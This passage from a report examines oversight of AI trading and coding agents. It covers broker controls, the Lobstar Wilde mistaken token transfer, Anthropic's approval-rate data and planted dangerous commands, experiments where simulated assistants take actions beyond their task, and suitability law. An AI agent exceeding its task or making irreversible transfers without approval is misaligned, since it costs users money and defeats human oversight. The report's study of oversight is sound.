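Neither paper reports the number of owners' vault visits, pauses or emergency sales, although the researchers had detailed records of the agents' decisions. Low returns do not prove that owners neglected their vaults, since they could have watched every trade and still lost money in a market where gains came mainly from other participants. Owners who volunteered for an openly experimental contest may have watched more closely than ordinary customers who connect an agent to a brokerage account.

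DXRG stored settings and strategies on a public blockchain, so researchers could partly measure oversight by counting how often each owner changed them and checking whether changes followed losses. This would show which owners made changes after the initial setup, but it would miss those who checked on their agents and were satisfied.

Other crypto services are harder to study. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of AI investment agents, rates four of them as difficult to observe because their activity is scattered across customers' private wallets, with no public treasury to audit.

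## Brokers and exchanges that let AI agents into customer accounts

On 27 May 2026, about two months after DX Terminal Pro closed, Robinhood launched a similar service for ordinary brokerage customers. Agentic Trading lets them connect an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to a brokerage account and have it place orders. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, followed with Coinbase for Agents on 11 June. The brokers eToro and Public also let customers connect their own agents, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

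On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its own app and needs no outside assistant. By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, about 0.5% of the firm's roughly 29 million. The company also reported that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but looking up a share price also counts as a use. At about 200 uses per account per day, most are probably requests for information.

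### How an instruction becomes an order

An outside assistant connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other companies' software. Robinhood publishes a list of tools, and the assistant's model determines which to use and what inputs to give them. The help page *Trading with your agent*, written when agents could trade only shares, lists ten tools.

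One of the company's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock, here given the invented ticker ROAR, every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. An assistant could carry this out as follows:

1. It searches for the company and gets the ticker.
2. It requests the current price and the previous day's closing price, and works out whether the fall has reached 2%.
3. It checks that the account has enough money and that Robinhood sells fractions of this share.
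4. It submits the order for review. Robinhood simulates the trade and returns any warnings.
5. It shows the customer the order and waits for a yes, unless the customer has told it not to ask.
6. It places the order. Robinhood carries out the trade, notifies the customer and adds it to the account's activity feed.

The fifth step is the weakest. Robinhood warns customers that an agent told to act without asking "can place trades without your confirmation". So with an outside assistant, whether the customer confirms a trade can depend on an instruction to the model, much like the written strategies in DX Terminal Pro.

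Robinhood also has no easy way to tell whether an order matches what the customer meant. Suppose ROAR opens 3% down and stays there all day. The customer probably wanted one purchase, but the instruction could also mean a purchase at every check. An agent that checked every five minutes during a normal US trading day would place 78 orders, each for the right stock and amount, and spend $7,800.

### Which controls are on by default

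Robinhood's controls differ in whether they work without any action by the customer.

| Control | Default | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trading account | Required | The agent can lose everything in the account |
| Notification of each trade | Sent automatically | It arrives after the trade |
| Approval of each trade, Robinhood Agents | On, but the customer can turn it off | The customer may approve a bad trade |
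| Approval of each trade, outside assistant | Depends on what the customer has told the assistant | The assistant may trade without asking |
| Limit on how much the agent can trade at a time | The customer chooses | Many small trades can add up |
| One-tap disconnection | Available at any time | The customer has to notice a problem first |
| Spending limit on an agent's credit card | Set by the customer during setup | The agent can make bad purchases below the limit |
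| Approval of each card purchase | Off unless the customer opts in | The agent may buy the wrong thing |

The approval default is fairly new. In its launch statement in May, Robinhood (2026) promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". In its September announcement, Robinhood made approval of each trade the default for the in-app agent. The current product page also describes approvals as on by default, but does not distinguish between the in-app agent and outside assistants. The help pages for outside assistants do not mention this default.

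The separate account is the strongest of these protections because it works even if the customer never checks the account. If the agent only buys shares outright, the customer can lose no more than the deposit. But Robinhood now warns on its agent page that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before release, also allowed for agent accounts that trade with borrowed money, which carries the same risk.

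### Stopping an agent in time

According to the launch statement, customers would keep oversight of their agents "24/7". The disclosures beneath it included a warning that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Both can be accurate, since customers can disconnect an agent at any hour but are usually asleep at night.

Under the employee terms, testers could set up automations that ran as often as once a minute and could place one or more trades each time. Someone who silenced their phone for a two-hour meeting could return to find that the agent had completed 120 rounds of trading. Pausing the agent prevented new orders but did not cancel any that Robinhood had already received. These terms applied to a test version, and the limits for customers may differ.

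The harm from an unwanted purchase depends on what the agent bought. A customer can usually sell shares in a large company within seconds for close to what they cost, but an option near expiry or a thinly traded token may have lost much of its value by the time the customer reads the notification.

Requiring approval would prevent such trades but also remove much of the product's appeal. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock and, in the company's words, "look for opportunities while you sleep". An agent that needs approval can find an opportunity overnight but cannot act on it until the customer wakes up. A strategy that proposed a trade every minute would produce 390 approval requests in a regular trading day. Customers with such strategies have a strong reason to turn approvals off, and those who leave them on may not read each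 request.

A limit on total daily trading would suit these strategies better. In the ROAR example, a limit of $200 a day would stop the agent after two purchases without the customer having to approve anything. A limit on each trade would not help, because every order was for only $100.

### Coinbase and its two kinds of service

Coinbase for Agents also relies mainly on separation and limits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026), customers connect an existing Coinbase account and set spending limits, and the agent can then trade cryptocurrency and pay for services. Live Bitcoin News' *This New Coinbase Feature Lets AI Agents Trade Crypto for You* reports that each agent works in an isolated portfolio and cannot reach the customer's other holdings without explicit permission. Customers can also cap the size of trades and restrict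 which assets the agent may buy. The company compares this to handing over a gift card instead of access to a bank account.

However, the customer can weaken this protection by giving the agent access to the main account, which Coin Insider reports is one of the options. An agent with that access could put far more money at risk than one with a small portfolio of its own.

Coinbase let agents trade derivatives from the start, whereas Robinhood began with shares. A $1,000 spending cap is still useful for derivatives trading, but an agent that uses leverage may lose the money quickly.

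Agents on Coinbase can also pay other people, while Robinhood's list of trading tools includes none for sending money out of the account. A mistaken payment is often harder to undo than a mistaken trade. An owner can sell an unwanted token, perhaps at a loss, but can recover a cryptocurrency payment only if the recipient agrees to return it.

Value the Markets' *Coinbase Launches AI Investment Advisor Under SEC Oversight* describes a separate Coinbase service, an AI adviser that, like the French robo-adviser, carries out the trades it proposes only after the customer explicitly confirms them. Coinbase therefore offers both this regulated adviser and a connection that lets outside agents act within limits. Robinhood has a similar pairing, since a sister company registered with the SEC as an investment adviser manages portfolios for customers who want that service.

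### Who pays when an agent errs

In its published terms, Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions and says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents. Customers are responsible for reviewing the account and making sure that the agent works as intended. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) points out that customers bear any losses even when approvals are off.

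Under the employee terms, trades that an agent makes without approval are "final and binding", and the tester alone must judge whether an investment is suitable. A notice counts as received once Robinhood sends it, even if the tester never opens it. Testers cannot complain through the agent's chat, which does not log complaints or pass them on.

In its launch statement, Robinhood promised that support staff could compare what a customer had asked the agent to do with what it did, and help resolve disputes. The company did not explain in the statement how staff would see a customer's conversation with another company's assistant, or promise compensation.

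These terms may not settle who would be legally liable, which Roberts considers unclear. Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is in much the same situation as one who asked the internet or a friend.

The comparison works best for outside assistants, which the customer chooses and instructs. It is less convincing for Robinhood Agents, because the firm selects the available models and supplies the tools that place the orders. Much also depends on what the customer asked for. A customer who types "Buy $200 of Ford stock" has made the investment decision and only needs the order placed. But if the customer asks an agent to look for opportunities overnight, the agent chooses the investments, as a portfolio manager would.

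Card purchases come under different rules. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a customer who connects an agent to a card has given it some authority. Similarly, a consumer who gives someone else the means to make electronic bank transfers is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Neither set of rules compensates customers for bad trades, and because both were written with human users in mind, it is uncertain how they apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions.

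### A gift about 1,500 times too large

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holding of one token instead. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating personal AI agents, and used a wallet its owner had set up himself. No broker or exchange was supervising it. The owner, writing as pashpashpash, explained what happened in the blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies him as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee.

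Pash had given the agent $50,000, a social media account and access to trading software, and told it to be itself and have fun. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money online.

The error began when the agent crashed. One of its tool calls had a name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every further request in that conversation. Pash found the agent inactive after more than six hours. He started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

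The agent used these to recover its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not recover the fact that it already owned a large number of them, which it had never saved to a file. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important information, but the crash bypassed this step.

A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of its token and checked its balance only afterwards. The balance was about 52 million tokens, and the agent treated all of them as the new purchase and sent them to the stranger.

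Pash put the tokens' value at about $450,000 and the OECD entry put it at $441,000, while ForkLog reported about $250,000. The estimates differ because they use different prices for the same holding. None of these figures is what the tokens would have fetched in a quick sale, because selling 5% of a new token's supply would push the price down. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

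The mistake also hurt Pash's own finances less than the headlines suggested, because the tokens had been a gift and the publicity brought in trading fees. Few owners could count on such luck, but he wrote that by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, six times what he had put in.

Some observers suspected at the time that a misplaced decimal or an interface error had caused the transfer, according to Whale Alert's summary, and Pash first suspected an attack. His later explanation is more convincing because he had the agent's records and could account for each step, though nobody else appears to have checked those records.

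Pash was better able to oversee his agent than most customers would be. He understood the software, had noticed the crash and had been talking to the agent shortly before the transfer. He learned of the mistake when people began tagging him online, and by then he could not reverse it.

A hard limit of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed the usual gifts and blocked this one. An approval request might also have worked if it showed the amount in dollars, since most people would question a $440,000 gift to a stranger. A request to send 52 million tokens is harder to judge for someone who does not know that $300 buys only about 36,000 of them.

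A separate account would have helped less, because the wallet was already separate from the rest of Pash's money. Strangers had raised its value far above his original deposit, so the most he could lose had risen without his deciding it. Owners of such accounts could regularly move gains elsewhere, or set limits in dollars rather than as a share of the balance.

### How often people asked AI to act in 2025

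Before these products existed, people very rarely asked AI systems to carry out financial tasks. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.53 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The researchers, all affiliated with the consultancy Stripe Partners, split the chats into single-topic conversations and trained one classifier to find those about finance and another to sort them by what the user wanted.

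They distinguished three levels of authority. A user could ask the AI for information, ask it to help shape a decision, or ask it to act. Requests to act made up less than 1% of the conversations they collected. Even that figure overstates the demand for automated trading, because most of these requests concerned budgeting and tracking, and some were for spending alerts. Yet about half of the users had discussed finance with an AI during the three months.

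The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to share their chat histories, and they were younger than the general population. In the American sample, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of all adults. People willing to share their chats may also be more relaxed than others about giving an AI access to their finances, or they may keep sensitive financial requests out of those chats.

The classifier is a bigger concern. Real requests to act were so scarce that Bilal and colleagues added 600 artificial examples, written by an OpenAI model, to the 2,800 real conversations in the training data. If fewer than 1% of those 2,800 were requests to act, as in the whole collection, the classifier had fewer than 28 real examples and learned mostly from artificial ones. It may have missed real requests that people worded differently.

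False alarms could instead make the measured rate too high. Suppose 100 of 100,000 finance conversations contain a request to act, and the classifier finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, it adds about 200 false cases. The measured rate would then be 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.1%. An exact percentage from such a classifier would therefore be unreliable, but only a very poor classifier would make a common behaviour look rare.

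The low rate may also reflect what the assistants could do at the time, since few people would ask a chatbot to buy shares if it had no access to their brokerage account. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts suggest that some demand appeared once the option existed, but the 2025 figure counts conversations rather than customers, so the two cannot be compared directly. Opening an agent account also does not mean letting the agent trade without approval. PYMNTS reports that 37% of the heaviest AI users rely on AI as their main tool for managing money, but people can do that without giving AI access to an account.

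Counting conversations will become a poorer measure of agent activity as agents take on standing tasks. If a customer tells an agent once to buy whenever a price falls, the agent may still be trading on that instruction months later.

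## How users of coding agents handle approval requests

The best large-scale evidence on how people supervise an AI agent that asks for approval comes from coding agents, which write and change software by editing files and running commands, and which often ask permission before they act. In one study, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. Reviewing code differs from reviewing a trade, but brokers and exchanges have not published comparable figures on how often customers approve, refuse or interrupt their AI agents.

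### More automatic approval and more interruptions

When Anthropic studied Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026, they had to approve each action by default but could switch on full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

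Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

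This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weak evidence of closer monitoring. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and they are by definition the people who kept using the product. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupted for these reasons in about 3 of every 100 turns.

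Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Asking helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire token holding without asking anyone.

### What the 93% and 97% figures count

The two approval rates that people quote for Claude Code, 93% and 97%, both refer to individual permission requests. The 93% figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks risky actions. The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic did not say what period either figure covers, so the difference is not good evidence that users became less careful.

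Both rates also leave out requests users never saw. By August, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request.

Users were much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. They rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but some of the gap may be arithmetic. If a task involves n requests and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is

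1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 requests, that is 39%. A user could therefore object to the same number of tasks either way. Rejecting a plan to get a better draft also wastes little work, since the agent has not done anything yet.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one about the overall purpose. A brokerage customer could judge "put $500 a month into these two funds" more easily than a long series of separate orders. But the agent may not keep to the plan, so the broker would need to enforce the $500 limit itself.

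### How often people catch a bad request

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

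The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic was also preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that auto mode beat human review. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, which would exaggerate the decline. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the problem.

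Two smaller experiments found much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

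| Experiment | How people reviewed requests | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary coding prompts | 14% |
| Yan | Approving every action | 60% |
| Yan | Writing standing rules first | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The instructions and a full log of events | 68% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 76% |

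Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked them about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison with the other group is not fully randomised. Some of the overreaching actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport, but among people who approved every action, 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions without having asked it to.

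The requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were often dangerous only because of earlier steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor, an approved recipient, a file containing raw invoice records. Stating a request's consequence plainly may help people notice such problems, though the 8-point improvement over showing the full log could be due to chance.

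Compared with the short description, the stated consequence raised median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approval of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%. The repeated $100 orders in the ROAR example present the same difficulty, since each looks harmless alone.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after seeing many of them. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the volume of requests is only part of the problem. Users have to pursue their own task while following actions that the agent produces faster than they can review. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes, because the agent now does the work that maintained those skills.

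Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other kinds of automation and do not track one group of agent users over time. The remedies they propose include deliberate pauses at important decisions, training, and rotating reviewers. Private investors usually can't rotate reviewers as a company can, because they have nobody to take over.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they monitor agents selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee was happy to leave an agent alone to write tests inside a restricted folder. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, about 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. These groups overlap by at least ten people,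 so the 40% includes some who still intervene.

Of the respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate their diligence, and the researchers recruited partly through professional contacts and social media. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read any of it.

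Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may approve out of habit or under time pressure. A broker should be similarly cautious about software that uses past approvals to determine which trades no longer need approval.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative approval requests contributed to 31. These requests typically displayed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files.

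### A trading agent with a human veto

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a small test of approval in trading. AllPath is a personal trading agent on a paper account, which follows live market prices but holds no real money. Each night, the agent reviewed the day and proposed changes to its own trading rules. Software checked, among other things, that each proposal was based on the current version of the rules and did not give the agent more authority. Zhang, the operator, then decided whether to accept it.

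Six such proposals passed the software checks between 11 and 27 August 2026. Zhang approved four and vetoed two, both of which would have added purchases near the current price after a rise. Zhang thought semiconductor shares were cyclical and preferred to wait for a lower price. The software could not have rejected the proposals for this reason, because it checked whether a change was valid, not whether it was a good investment. Zhang and Li do not report the account's returns, so it is unclear whether the vetoes helped, though seven weeks of returns would have been little evidence anyway.

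For the next five weeks, nightly proposals that passed the checks took effect automatically. The agent added 19 rules this way, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, typically after about eight days. Zhang still reviewed the changes, but only after they took effect, so a bad rule on a real account could have lost money before Zhang removed it.

Over the same five weeks, Zhang approved 53 of 57 rule changes proposed through the chat feature. This 93% approval rate matches one of the Claude Code figures, but Zhang had also vetoed coherent proposals and found several faults by hand, so a high approval rate is compatible with careful review. Even so, Zhang took days to discover that four strategies had inactive stop-losses, because every screen displayed them as normal.

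### Why an approval rate cannot measure care

Suppose 3 of every 100 orders an agent proposes are bad. One customer refuses those three. Another refuses three at random, and so approves 97% of the bad ones on average. Both approve 97% of all orders, so a broker would have to know which orders were bad to tell the two customers apart.

Anthropic notes in its February study that people can run software to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in finance may take significant effort. A brokerage customer can check that an order names the right company and amount, but cannot test in advance whether the share is a good purchase. Letting an agent finish and then inspecting the result works for many coding tasks, but it is a poor way to judge investments.

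Mistakes in code are also often easier to undo. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, grade agents' actions by how reversible they are:

| Action | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Proposing a code change for review | Reversible |
| Merging code into the main version | Semi-reversible |
| Trading within a period that allows cancellation | Partially reversible |
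| Sending a payment or wire transfer | Irreversible |

Interrupting an agent is less useful when each action is final. A programmer who stops a coding agent halfway through a task can usually discard the unfinished work, but disconnecting a trading agent leaves the customer with every position it has opened. There are exceptions on both sides, since a coding agent can delete a company's only copy of a database, and a customer can often sell an unwanted share at a small loss.

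Other differences could make brokerage customers more careful than programmers. They have their own money at stake, and someone who approves one trade a month will have little approval fatigue. But many programmers could have written the code they review, while some customers use an agent because they do not know how to choose investments. The coding records do not show which of these differences matters most, so the 14% catch rate for bad requests should not be assumed to apply to brokerage customers.

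### What a broker would have to measure

Hsu and colleagues suggest that firms record how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest planting incorrect proposals, which the system intercepts before they take effect, to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve almost everything reflexively, the firm should stop classifying the agent as one whose actions a person approves, even if its settings require approval.

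A broker could adapt this test for customers who had agreed to take part. It might occasionally present an order for ten times the usual amount, for a company with a similar name, or for a product that the customer's instructions rule out. The broker would block the order even if the customer approved it. Two figures would then be needed:

detection rate = planted orders refused ÷ planted orders shown

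sound approval rate = sound orders approved ÷ sound orders shown

The second figure matters because a customer who refused every request would have a perfect detection rate. The broker should also compare detection rates after few and many earlier requests to find out whether customers' attention fades.

If the true detection rate were about 14%, such a test could usually estimate it to within 2 percentage points with roughly 1,150 planted orders, one per customer. That number of orders is less than 1% of the number of accounts that Robinhood customers had opened for agents by September.

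Planted orders can test only whether customers notice clear errors and breaches of their instructions, because nobody can know in advance which ordinary investments will do badly. They also cannot test customers who have turned approvals off. For those customers, the broker could measure how long they take to pause or disconnect an agent after a known fault, such as a duplicated order, and how much the agent trades in the meantime.

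## Suitability rules as a model of oversight

Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when a coding agent asked them to, so a customer's own review of an agent's financial decisions may also be a weak safeguard. Suitability rules make the firm share responsibility by requiring an investment to fit the customer's aims, means and tolerance for loss, whether or not the customer is paying attention. But a firm usually has this duty only if it recommended the investment or manages the account.

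### What US brokers have to establish

The older of the two main US rules is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. A broker who recommends an investment must make reasonable efforts to learn the customer's age, finances, other investments, tax status, experience, aims, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. The broker then has three duties:

- **Reasonable basis:** understand the investment well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors.
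- **Customer-specific:** have good reason to believe that it suits this customer.
- **Quantitative:** have good reason to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive, even if each trade looks suitable alone.

Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has covered recommendations to people investing for personal, family or household purposes. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-18* (2020) explains that Rule 2111 does not apply to these recommendations. Rule 2111 still protects other customers, such as companies. A large institution can take over the customer-specific judgement from the broker if it is able to evaluate the risks and states that it is making that judgement itself. If the institution has delegated its decisions to an agent, such as an investment adviser, the broker must instead consider the agent's ability to evaluate the risks.

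The SEC's *Regulation best interest*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, keeps the three duties but makes them stricter. The broker must reasonably believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, taking costs into account, and must not put its own interests first. It must also disclose its fees and conflicts of interest in writing. Customers cannot waive these protections, according to SEC staff in *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020).

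All of this applies when the broker makes a recommendation. *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the SEC release that introduced the rule, confirmed that brokers have no general duty to monitor accounts afterwards. But a broker who agrees to review an account every quarter must meet the standard at each review. If the broker then says nothing, the SEC treats the silence as a recommendation to hold. Without such an agreement, a customer who loses a job can be left with an investment that is no longer suitable without the broker having broken this rule.

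### The European and British versions

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, imposes a suitability duty on firms that give personal advice or manage portfolios. ESMA's guidelines (hosted by Better Regulation, 2018) require firms to assess a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Because portfolio managers make decisions on the client's behalf, the duty also covers trades that the client never sees in advance.

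*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires a firm that offers periodic suitability assessments to carry them out at least once a year. A firm with an ongoing client relationship must also keep its information about the client up to date.

Other services, such as carrying out a client's orders, require only a check of the client's knowledge and experience, which ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) calls the appropriateness test. The firm does not have to ask whether the client can afford a loss. For simple products such as ordinary listed shares, a firm can usually skip even this test when the client initiates the order.

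| Rule | What triggers it | What the firm assesses | When it applies again |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | A recommendation outside the SEC rule | The customer's full investment profile | At the next recommendation |
| Regulation Best Interest | A recommendation to an individual | The full profile, costs and the broker's conflicts | At the next recommendation or agreed review |
| MiFID II suitability | Personal advice or portfolio management | Knowledge, finances and objectives | At each recommendation or decision, and at any periodic assessment |
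| MiFID II appropriateness | Most other services, with an exception for simple products | Knowledge and experience | No regular review of the account |

Britain kept the EU rules when it left the EU. In October 2025 its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), moved the detailed requirements into its own rulebook. According to the FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025), the move did not change policy, so firms could follow the requirements as before.

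### Why self-directed accounts fall outside

The SEC states that Regulation Best Interest does not apply to self-directed trades, even if the customer receives separate recommendations from the same broker. Robinhood's agent accounts are self-directed, so an order from a customer's outside assistant would not normally trigger a suitability check.

A broker could still take on a duty by promoting the account. SEC staff say that advising a customer to open a self-directed account counts as a recommendation, even if the broker will never advise on trades in it. A message written for one customer, such as "you trade options often, so you should open an agent account", is more likely to count than general advertising. After sending such a message, the broker would need good reason to believe that the account was in that customer's best interest. The duty would cover the choice of account but not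 the agent's later trades.

The term "recommendation" has no precise definition. FINRA treats it as a question of facts and circumstances, and SEC staff ask whether a message could reasonably be seen as a "call to action". An AI assistant that tells its user to buy a particular share today would seem to meet that description. But Regulation Best Interest binds only brokers, dealers and the people associated with them. If the assistant comes from an independent software company, the broker can truthfully say that it made no recommendation.

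A smaller gap remains in Europe. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to AI assistants, which can analyse portfolios and initiate trades. If the broker only carries out the orders, it usually has to do no more than an appropriateness test. That test suits delegation poorly, because the client may understand shares well without knowing what the assistant will buy.

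### Two measures of excessive trading

The quantitative duty is the part of suitability law that software can apply most easily. Regulators began with brokers who earned a commission on every trade and so had a reason to trade too much, a practice known as churning. Two ratios help to identify it:

turnover = purchases in a year ÷ average equity

cost-to-equity ratio = trading costs in a year ÷ average equity

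Equity here is the value of the account minus any borrowed money. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) formally defines turnover slightly differently, as purchases divided by the average monthly investment, excluding loans.

Suppose an account has average equity of $20,000, and over a year the broker recommends purchases totaling $150,000 that cost the customer $5,000 in commissions and other charges. Turnover is 7.5 and the cost-to-equity ratio is 25%, so the investments must gain 25% before the customer makes any money.

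Both figures exceed the customary warning levels in FINRA's notice, a turnover of 6 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 20%. These are not fixed limits. In one case, the SEC found a turnover of 3.21 and a cost ratio of 8.7% excessive because the customers had conservative aims. In 1989, a disciplinary committee of FINRA's predecessor accepted a turnover of 9.6 for customers who wanted to speculate and could afford to lose. Repeatedly selling recently bought investments to buy others can be enough to prove excessive trading without either ratio.

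The two ratios have a simple relationship:

cost-to-equity ratio = turnover × cost per dollar of purchases

In the example, each dollar of purchases costs 3.3 cents, so a turnover of 7.5 uses up 25% of the account. If trading costs only a tenth of a cent per dollar, the same turnover uses up 0.75%. The agent would need a turnover of 200 to reach the 20% level, which means buying about $16,000 of investments every trading day in a $20,000 account. A turnover of 6 is therefore a poor warning sign where trading is very cheap, and the cost ratio is more useful.

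Where trading is expensive, an agent can reach the warning level very quickly. At DX Terminal Pro's fees, buying and selling with the whole balance five times would have cost about 21% of it, and an agent that traded every five minutes could have done this in under an hour. The memecoins it traded were very different from the holdings in an ordinary brokerage account, but the ratio is calculated the same way, and a firm that calculated it once a month would detect the problem far too late.

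Neither ratio would catch every runaway agent. The agent in the ROAR example bought $100 of the same stock every five minutes because it misunderstood its instructions. If it spent an entire $10,000 account this way and never sold anything, its turnover would be only about 1. The harm would come from concentration in a single stock, which needs a separate test.

### From control to recommendation

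Until 2020, a broker could recommend far too many trades without breaching the quantitative duty, provided that the customer controlled the account. FINRA had to prove that the broker controlled the account, either formally through discretionary authority or in practice. A broker had control in practice if the customer routinely followed the advice because they could not evaluate it and exercise independent judgement.

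In *Follansbee v. Davis, Skaggs* (1982), a US appeals court asked whether the customer had enough intelligence and understanding to evaluate the broker's recommendations and reject an unsuitable one. Courts considered factors such as education, age and investment experience. A customer who always said yes had not necessarily lost control, since a capable person might have agreed with the advice. Similarly, when users of coding agents approve most actions, they could be agreeing with the agent or failing to oversee it.

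The control test came partly from fraud cases, in which regulators had to show who was responsible for starting the trades. FINRA concluded in 2018 that the test had come to protect unscrupulous brokers. Customers in effect had to admit that they were too unsophisticated to understand their own accounts, even when the broker had clearly recommended too many trades.

Regulation Best Interest dropped the control requirement, and FINRA removed it from Rule 2111 in 2020. The SEC refused one brokerage firm's request to exempt active traders. A broker may take a customer's wish to trade often into account, but still needs good reason to believe that the whole series of trades is in the customer's interest. A firm cannot avoid the test by spreading its recommendations among several employees. Examiners still find excessive series of recommended trades, according to FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*,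 part of its 2026 oversight report.

These changes help customers who receive recommendations, but they do much less for a customer with an AI agent, because someone must still prove that the broker recommended the trades. Under an older principle in FINRA's disciplinary decisions, trades that a broker makes using discretion over an account count as implicitly recommended. If a regulator decided that an agent run by the broker was using the broker's discretion, the agent's trades could face the same tests as recommendations. Robinhood would presumably dispute this, as it says that hosting an agent is not financial advice. The principle would be even harder to apply to an assistant that the customer chose and connected.

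### Written authority and the review of every order

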